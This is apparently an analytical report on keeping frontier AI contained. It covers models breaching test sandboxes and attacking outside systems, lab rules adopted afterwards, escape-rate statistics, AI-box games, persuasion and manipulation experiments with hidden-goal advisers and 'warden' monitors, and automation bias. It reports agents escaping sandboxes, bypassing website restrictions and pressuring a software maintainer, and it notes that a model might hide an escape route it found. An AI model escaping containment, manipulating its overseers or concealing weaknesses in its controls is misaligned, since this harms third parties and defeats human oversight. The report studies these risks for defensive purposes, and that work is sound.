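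Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main caveats. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to expect a member of the public to break into a bank with ChatGPT. They are less reassuring about sandboxes, because models in hacking tests usually have their safeguards off, and nobody was closely watching OpenAI's and Anthropic's sandboxes either. The quickest run used an estimated $50 of computing and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so isolation that depends on someone reading the logs a week later would be too slow to stop a similar attack.

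Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge from the top "Elite" category, so a containment system as hard to break as those targets might still work for now.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also less dramatic than the tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the December result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A week earlier, it had described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI to exploit familiar mistakes faster and more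 cheaply.

AI can also help defenders. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found in the process. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. If AI makes them much easier to produce, developers could build sandboxes from software proven free of whole classes of flaw, as the Guillotine chip's designers wanted for their hypervisor.

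A proof establishes only the specific property that was proved. One of the October results shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is useful but narrow. Such proofs might have removed some of the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, but they would not have helped at Anthropic, where the connection could have stayed open even if every program had worked perfectly. Someone would have had to prove that no route led from the sandbox to the internet, and keep that true whenever an engineer changed the network.

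Attackers probably have the advantage at the moment against ordinary companies with old software and thousands of employees. A test laboratory is easier to defend because its owner can choose every program inside, allow almost no connections, rebuild the whole system after each run and stop everything at the first alarm. A bank can't do any of that with its payment system. The December result therefore shows that an ordinary, competently designed network can no longer be relied on for containment, but not that isolation is hopeless.

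### The rules since the summer

Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a common set of practices, and says that it follows them too:

- Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and testers check this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model itself tries to break out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
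- Testers confirm that the task has a solution, since models facing an impossible one tend to look elsewhere.
- Instructions say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if it goes out of bounds.

Checking the connection takes little effort and would very probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. Having a model try to break out first is a good way to find mistakes, but a misaligned model that found one would have a reason not to report it. Testers could reduce that risk by having a different model look as well.

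OpenAI mainly strengthened the barrier around its tests. It now requires risky tests to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, so that a failure in one shouldn't open the other. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach, which is the change most directly aimed at what went wrong. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false are now expected to pause the activity. If the system had classed the alert of 27 June as severe, this rule might have ended the test two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

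AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time and is adding live monitoring. Anthropic later suspended live internet access in all its internal tests.

These rules restore several of the safeguards that isolation had replaced, and they add layers that fail for different reasons. They also slow down research, and most are promises that outsiders can't easily check. The rules are also harder to follow than to announce. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests in August, it found several more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

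### What would settle the question

The figure of one run in 23,500 looks like a failure rate for isolation, but it combines two quantities:

breaches per run = share of runs with a way out × chance that the model takes it

Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which a model could have had internet access, whether or not it did. If every run had a way out, the models took it about once in 23,500 runs. If only 1 percent had one, the models took it in about one in 235 of those runs.

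In AISI's tests, every run had a way out, and agents misused it in 10 of 122 runs (8 percent). If the models in Anthropic's tests had misused available connections at the same rate, the six breaches there would suggest that only about 73 of the 141,006 runs had one. The tasks and models differed, so 73 is not a serious estimate. But the calculation shows that six breaches could mean either that models rarely misuse a way out or that they rarely have one.

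The choice of what to count matters even more. In September, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other breach as serious. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking tests, so the resulting rate of seven runs in 481 million, or one in 69 million, makes the risk look misleadingly low.

Better data would start with audited isolation. An independent auditor would confirm before each batch of runs that no way out exists, and check for breaches afterwards. Developers would publish the number of runs and breaches, including breaches that did no harm. Even with no breaches, a developer would need about three million runs to be 95 percent confident that the true breach rate was below one in a million runs, and that result would apply only to similar models and tasks.

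Failed escape attempts also matter, because a barrier that no model has tested may be weak, even if nothing has escaped. One that has withstood 10,000 determined attempts deserves some trust. Developers could break down the counts of failed and successful attempts by model generation to see whether barriers are improving faster than the models inside them. They could also occasionally plant a harmless opening and measure how long staff take to notice it.

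Some of this work has begun. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, including escapes from tests, made-up results and actions that users didn't want. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let outsiders lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. METR's list has the same limitation as ESET's list of 17 attacks, since it omits the number of runs that went well, which the developers could work out from their logs.

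## Whether people stay in charge of an AI that advises them

Even a perfectly isolated AI gives its answers to someone, and isolation doesn't limit how those answers affect the person reading them. The AI might talk the reader into something, or the reader might stop checking its answers. Persuasion gets more attention, but unchecked advice is already a common problem.

### The gatekeeper games

Yudkowsky set up his role-played games in 2002 to test the common claim that a determined gatekeeper could always say no. One player acts as the boxed AI and another as the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out, so tricking someone into typing the wrong words doesn't count. The rules also forbid real bribes and threats. The gatekeeper may be as stubborn or illogical as they like, provided they keep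 talking.

Yudkowsky won the first two games, in which he had offered to pay the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if he lost. He later played three more with thousands of dollars at stake and, by his own account in a 2008 essay, won one and lost two. Justin Corwin played 26 games and, according to Bloom and Multicore, got out in many but not all of them. Corwin set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him.

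Yudkowsky never published the conversations. His rules let the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more, because onlookers would otherwise insist that they would have resisted the argument. He has a point, but the secrecy means that nobody can find out why a gatekeeper gave in. The gatekeeper may have found an argument overwhelming, or may have decided that a real superintelligence would win and that it was therefore honest to lose.

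The players were also an unusual sample, because Yudkowsky accepted only people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. That makes his wins more surprising, but releasing a pretend AI does no harm, and people may guard a real one more carefully. Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

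Some of the rules favour the AI player, who decides how any test within the game turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that they have supplied one, whereas a real gatekeeper could test the cure on mice. Another rule favours the gatekeeper, who doesn't lose by accepting the blueprint for a dangerous machine, even though a real AI could act through a user who built it.

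The games are decent evidence against the boast that one would never let the AI out, since some very confident people did. A later player described the same experience in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. But the games don't show how often a trained gatekeeper would give in, and a gatekeeper who held out against a human player might not hold out against a more capable AI.

### What persuasion experiments measure

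Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since measured persuasion with much larger samples. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

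The 56 elite debaters who faced the AI had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. To prepare for a second attempt, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them.

| Who did the persuading | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
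|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

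The effect extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters a great deal for elections but much less for a gatekeeper, because the AI has to persuade a gatekeeper only once.

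Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. In one group, a chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation.

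Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) agrees that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that the effects seen in studies have appeared in real politics.

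But an adviser already has its user's attention. Somebody who asks an AI whether to approve a bridge design has raised the subject and wants to hear the case for and against. If the AI had aims of its own, the exchange would be more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of hints, so the 21-point figure is probably more relevant. The eight-week result is reassuring about a different danger, an adviser that tries to shift its user's views on matters outside its job.

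Neither figure applies directly to that engineer. People can change their minds about a tax without personal consequences, but an engineer who approves a bad bridge could lose their career. On the other hand, the engineer may have no settled opinion about an unfamiliar design, and so be easier to persuade.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advisers with a hidden goal. The 120 participants talked to an AI and then made decisions, such as which of two candidates to hire, which fund to invest in, and whether to give a coding agent access to their home folder. When the AI was secretly pushing for a particular choice, such as the weaker candidate, people made that choice 65.4 percent of the time. Some of them would have done so anyway, and the stakes were imaginary. Still, the rate is high for a small, fast model, and in most of the tasks people had the facts they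 needed to choose better.

### When the adviser is usually right

An AI doesn't have to persuade people who accept its answers by default. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on how well people and AIs perform together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

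*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Pairs outperformed both the person and the AI working alone by 0.46 when the person was better, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one of the experiments, cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People improved a lot with the AI's advice, but would have improved more if they had always followed it.

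The same pattern appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on the subject, nearly all of them absent from the earlier study. Human-AI pairs did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The loss also isn't universal. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023, and that pairs tended to gain when creating something and lose when making a decision, which is a gatekeeper's job.

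These experiments measured accuracy, mostly with AIs that gave the best answers they could. But they suggest that people are bad at telling which of an AI's answers to reject, and a human safeguard depends on that skill.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, can badly affect experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80 percent when the suggestions were right and between 20 and 45 percent when the suggestions were wrong. The most experienced radiologists were the least misled, but even they misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

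A better AI adviser can make people less careful. In one experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI studied applications less closely than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one, and made worse choices. People also disregard correct advice, so telling everyone to be more sceptical wouldn't necessarily help.

In medicine, an AI adviser can be much more accurate than the people reading its advice. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which test to order next. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22 percent from memory and 36 percent with reference books and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent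 and physicians 47 percent.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI. Park (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네*, relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals would send such hard cases to specialists or a team. The cases were simulations, and the study didn't establish whether patients would do better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has started a study with a Boston hospital of how the system performs with real patients.

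Even so, if the doctors' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, a supervising doctor who overruled the AI at every disagreement would do far more harm than good. In 100 of the hard cases, a doctor with reference books would be right and the AI wrong about 6 times, and the reverse would happen about 53 times.

This problem gets worse as the adviser improves. The table below assumes yes-or-no questions, a person who is right 80 percent of the time, and mistakes that are unrelated.

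| How often the AI is right | Disagreements per 1,000 questions | AI is right | Person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440 | 120 | 320 |
| 80% | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| 90% | 260 | 180 | 80 |
| 99% | 206 | 198 | 8 |

With the best AI in the table, a person who always insisted on their own answer would prevent 8 mistakes and cause 198. They could reasonably stop insisting, without being lazy or swayed by flattery. But a misaligned AI could build up the same record, like the agent that handles small refunds perfectly, and the person would have learned to accept its answers, including the rare harmful one.

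There are two ways to address this problem. One is to treat a disagreement as a reason to ask someone else instead of a reason to overrule the AI. This delays about a fifth of the answers, which is a lot for a hospital but not for a laboratory deciding whether to build something irreversible. The other is to weigh how bad each mistake would be. In the bottom row, overruling the AI is still worthwhile if wrongly accepting its advice does more than about 25 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. The ratio is plainly lower than that for a delivery schedule, but it might be a million for releasing a new microbe. So a person can remain a useful check on the most dangerous decisions even when the AI is much better informed, provided that refusing is safe and the person's employer will tolerate many mistaken refusals.

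### Approval in practice

Coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, which gives people a chance to veto their actions many times a day. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of these requests.

That approval rate is weak evidence that people are careless, because nearly all the requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 percent and a user who never read anything would approve 100 percent. The more important measure is how many dangerous requests people approve, and someone has to plant dangerous requests to find that out.

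People also become more likely to give up the veto as they get used to the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but it only works for actions that somebody can undo.

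Soldiers may have only seconds to use a veto. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew could have held fire, but the Tornado didn't respond to the signal that checks for friendly aircraft, and the British inquiry found that the crew's training hadn't focused on recognizing false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, since a heavy missile attack would leave no time for anything else.

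The Patriot's crew had the authority to refuse, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. A gatekeeper whose only information about a design is the AI's own explanation is in much the same position, even though the Patriot's software followed fixed rules and was nothing like a language model.

### Helping people keep their own judgment

Making the AI give its reasons is a safeguard when people can check them, but otherwise it only helps the AI persuade them. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AIs that explained themselves, although the experiments differed in other ways too, so the explanations may not have been the cause. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An AI with aims of its own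 would also write its own explanations, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a long list of false claims can be very convincing.

Warning people that an AI may try to persuade them has mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on their political views. One version of the warning showed them the chatbot's exact instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning also helps. In *Just the Facts* (2026), however, an AI that argued people out of conspiracy theories was about as effective when they knew it would try to persuade them. It became much less persuasive only when it had to argue without evidence. Perhaps people who are warned discount one-sided political arguments but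 are still persuaded by good evidence, which would be ideal.

Disclosure has a more basic limitation when the AI itself is misaligned. Showing users the AI's instructions reveals a company's order to sell something, but not an aim that the AI picked up in training, because nobody wrote that aim down.

A second adviser can help without knowing the first one's aim in advance. Wachowiak and colleagues added a "warden", another AI that read the conversation and privately warned the user of possible manipulation but couldn't block anything. With the warden, people made the choice the dishonest AI was steering them toward 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent without it. The warden was an older and weaker model than the AI it watched, so this form of oversight may still work when the overseer is somewhat less capable.

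The warden also made people suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for example, it tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths for manipulation. People rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, so some may have started deferring to it instead of the adviser, which is an improvement only while the warden is honest. Both models came from Google's Gemini family, and in real use two related models might share a bias that neither would report.

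Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this along with other ways of making people stop and think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). As a group, these methods reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Committing first seems to protect independence more than accuracy. It therefore suits decisions where mistakenly rejecting the AI's advice does little harm, but in routine diagnosis it might well make patients worse off.

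Developers could also limit the AI to facts that somebody can check. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AIs discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. AIs with permission to lie could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting the theories. Those AIs followed the instruction, but a misaligned one might not, so software or another person would have to check its claims. Even then, the AI could mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

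The limit on length and speed in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment is easier to enforce. Any program that passes on the AI's messages can cut them to about 50 words and delay each one by a minute and a half, which requires neither interpreting the messages nor trusting the AI. In the experiment, the limit eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters. But the AI could still argue like a well-prepared debating champion, which is why low-bandwidth oracles go further and allow only a choice from a short list. The limit on length and speed would matter little to a gatekeeper who mainly needs to decide yes or no, but an engineer who needs a hundred-page design couldn't work under it.

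### Testing the person as well as the AI

No experiment so far has combined professionals doing their normal work over months, an adviser that is nearly always right, and an occasional answer that is deliberately and harmfully wrong. Airports already do something similar to test luggage screeners. Their software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a bag, and managers check whether the screener notices.

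An AI version could give engineers or doctors recommendations on realistic cases, with one harmful recommendation planted in every 1,000. Three groups would receive the same planted errors from advisers that otherwise made mistakes 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent of the time. If people caught most of the planted errors from the least reliable adviser and few from the most reliable, better advisers would be weakening the check. If people caught similar shares in all three groups, that would justify much more confidence in a human reader as a safeguard than current evidence does. Researchers would also count how much good advice each group rejected, since a group that refused everything would catch every planted error.

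The experiment is small enough to run. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80 percent from one of 50 percent takes about 40 planted errors in each group, or 40,000 recommendations. Forty professionals each handling 50 a day would finish in 20 working days. The experiment should run longer, because complacency takes time to develop. It could then test wardens and prior commitment on further groups.

Writing the planted errors would be the hardest part, for the same reason that red teams struggle with very capable systems. To go further, the researchers could ask a capable AI to write the harmful recommendations, with other experts ready to stop anyone from carrying one out.

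## Whether developers keep the distance when it is costly

Keeping powerful AI at a distance takes staff time and computing and delays a developer's work, while a rival that skips the same safeguards avoids those burdens. After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published some information about the burden of their safeguards, so it can be roughly estimated.

### What the safeguards cost

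OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and delayed many other jobs until engineers could move them to better isolated machines. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts who estimate that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in cost $4 million to $15 million, which is modest for a company of OpenAI's size.

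OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It kept some smaller experiments on hold. In September a misconfiguration let a model get online during training, and OpenAI stopped again, this time for 11 days, according to Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026). The second pause also covered OpenAI's internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 percent of a year.

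Monitoring continually uses computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use. If a developer monitored all its models at that rate, it could run them about 17 percent less on the same budget. If its computing doubled every year, it would stay about three months behind a rival that grew as fast but had no monitors. The real delay should be shorter, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its computing this way.

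Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. This began in April, before anybody knew about the break-ins, so its purpose was mostly to protect a company whose models had become worth stealing. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. After the July disclosures, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, along with outside hacking tests, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

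OpenAI and Anthropic differed less than Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested in mid-August. The article described them as diverging because Anthropic had just said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, but Anthropic's account two weeks later showed that it had paused some training too.

Both companies therefore made a real sacrifice that no law required. But the pauses were short, and each company decided when to end its own. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training in October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI can't yet fully isolate its tests, because staff need some outside connections to run and monitor them.

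### What customers want

Gwern's prediction that buyers would prefer agents is holding up well. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents, called Dots, on its more expensive plans. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). Some of them may have tried it only once, but that is still a large number of accounts for a product that acts on its users' behalf.

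Distance can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, let it act without approval about twice as often as new users do. If people really do become more permissive with practice, the average will rise as customers gain experience, even if Anthropic changes nothing. (Some of the difference may arise because cautious people give up on the product early.)

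Safeguards also become more disruptive as agents take on longer jobs. OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly when an agent had been running for a long time. A monitor that wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000 would interrupt about 1 percent of ten-action jobs, but about 63 percent of 1,000-action jobs. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the action and continue. When a company uses the model through its own software, the job stops, which gives the company a good reason to ask for a less sensitive monitor.

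### Rivals and the companies' own reliance on AI

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and the leading companies are close to one another in capability. A developer that stops for a month can lose customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, according to Axios. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. He also said that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, which is a pressure in favor of pausing.

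Developers in a hurry can weaken safeguards without deciding to drop them. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. The company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. The freeze was the right decision, but the flaws had built up while the review process was still officially in place.

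Developers' reliance on AI may be the strongest pressure against keeping the distance. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Cutting a model off from the company's systems interrupted an experiment when people wrote the code, but now it could interrupt most of the company's engineering, including its security work. OpenAI accepted this kind of disruption when it halted internal use of its most advanced models in September, but the same decision will get harder with every job that people hand over to AI.

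### Whether sealed tests hide what a model can do

In August 2026, shortly after models attacked real organizations during tests, some security specialists argued for connecting test sandboxes to the internet. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, said that a test has to come "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). He and others suggested controlled access for certain models. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, said that models were already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not".

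Lahav has a serious point. If a sealed test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it to millions of people with too few safeguards, which could do far more harm than a breach during the test. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that Irregular isn't neutral, since its own mistakes had let models reach the internet. That is a reason to check the argument, but not to dismiss it. Charosky's point is much weaker, because past accidents don't justify more of them.

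However, a test can be realistic without being online. OpenAI found that Astra could break through a hardened browser and operating system, both of which a laboratory can run on its own machines. AISI's hardest simulated network showed that a test can also realistically imitate a whole company's network offline. Sealed tests are poorly suited to attacks on people, such as the pressure an agent put on a software maintainer in AISI's July incident, but consenting volunteers could play the targets.

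Tests with internet access also harm third parties. At the rate in AISI's July exercise, agents would take unsanctioned action in about 82 of every 1,000 runs. Live monitoring might stop many of those runs early. Anthropic now allows internet access in hacking tests that outsiders run on its unreleased models only as an exception, after working with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. That order seems right, because the developer checks the monitoring before it allows access.

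### Where the distance has grown

So far, the people who favour sealed tests have mostly won. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both isolate such tests by default.

Anthropic went further on 9 October by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some run by government agencies, or worked around the sites' restrictions. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the summer's break-ins. This is better evidence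 of restraint than the summer pauses, because the company acted over small harms instead of waiting for another large one.

Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would train on a stored copy of the web until better safeguards existed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed sandboxes as the way to contain models during research.

| Setting | What changed in the second half of 2026 | Distance |
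|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its most advanced models | A stored copy of the web replaced the live one | Grew |
| Anthropic's internal evaluations | The company suspended live internet access | Grew |
| AISI's hacking tests | Internet access stopped being standard | Grew |
| OpenAI's Dots | Agents that can send email and make purchases reached the $20 plan | Shrank |
| Meta's Muse | More than 10 million people set up accounts in six weeks | Shrank |

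Developers increased distance inside laboratories, where models often run without their usual safeguards, and reduced it in products, where those safeguards are on. This division makes some sense, because using a stored copy of the web makes laboratory work only somewhat less realistic, while an agent limited to a stored copy couldn't book a flight. But it also means that developers have mostly kept their distance where customers don't notice. The October suspension, for example, applied to evaluations and not to the Claude that customers use.

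### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about giving up much more than distance. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some people at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for keeping people in charge, and The Straits Times quotes their warnings against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control".

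Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

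Handing some decisions to AI can save lives, for example when an AI is much more accurate than a doctor. But even an AI with an excellent record may be misaligned, and a society that hands over its most important decisions might not be able to take them back.

Amodei distinguishes between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Those extremes are clear, but much work falls between them. An agent that drafts a hospital's budget is completing a task. If nobody at the hospital can still judge the budget or write another one, the agent is also deciding who gets treated. A more useful test is whether the people affected could still overrule the AI and manage without it.

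Axios summed up the vision under dispute as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase recalls Sotala's warning that an AI could end up in charge without leaving its box. None of the leaders in the dispute openly defended that outcome, but their companies all sell AI that takes over work and decisions from people. The permissions these companies seek for their products are therefore much better evidence of whether distance will last than the leaders' statements are.

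### When one developer's restraint helps

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a developer has 100 customers and that each one's use of its AI carries 10 units of expected harm a year. New limits cut this to 4 units but make the product less useful, so some customers leave for a rival. Total harm still falls as long as the share who leave stays below

(old harm − new harm) / (rival's harm − new harm)

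where each figure is the expected harm per customer.

| Rival's harm per customer | Share of customers who can leave before total harm rises |
|---|---|
| 10 units | All of them |
| 15 units | 55% |
| 30 units | 23% |

Restraint can backfire this way only if the rival is a good deal more dangerous than the developer used to be and many customers switch to it. The calculation treats harm as proportional to the number of customers, which is reasonable for bad advice or misdirected payments but not for a catastrophe that a single model could cause. The risk of such a catastrophe depends on whether anybody builds and releases that model.

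A lead over rivals helps a lot with that kind of harm. If the nearest rival is four months behind, 25 days of pauses use up about a fifth of the lead. Once the lead is gone, another developer has the most capable model, outside the careful developer's boundary. A pause is therefore most useful when the developer spends it on work with lasting benefits. OpenAI found flaws in open-source isolation software that other companies also use, and sent fixes to the projects behind it. Anthropic's rules for outside testers could also make its rivals' tests safer, since some of those testers work for several developers.

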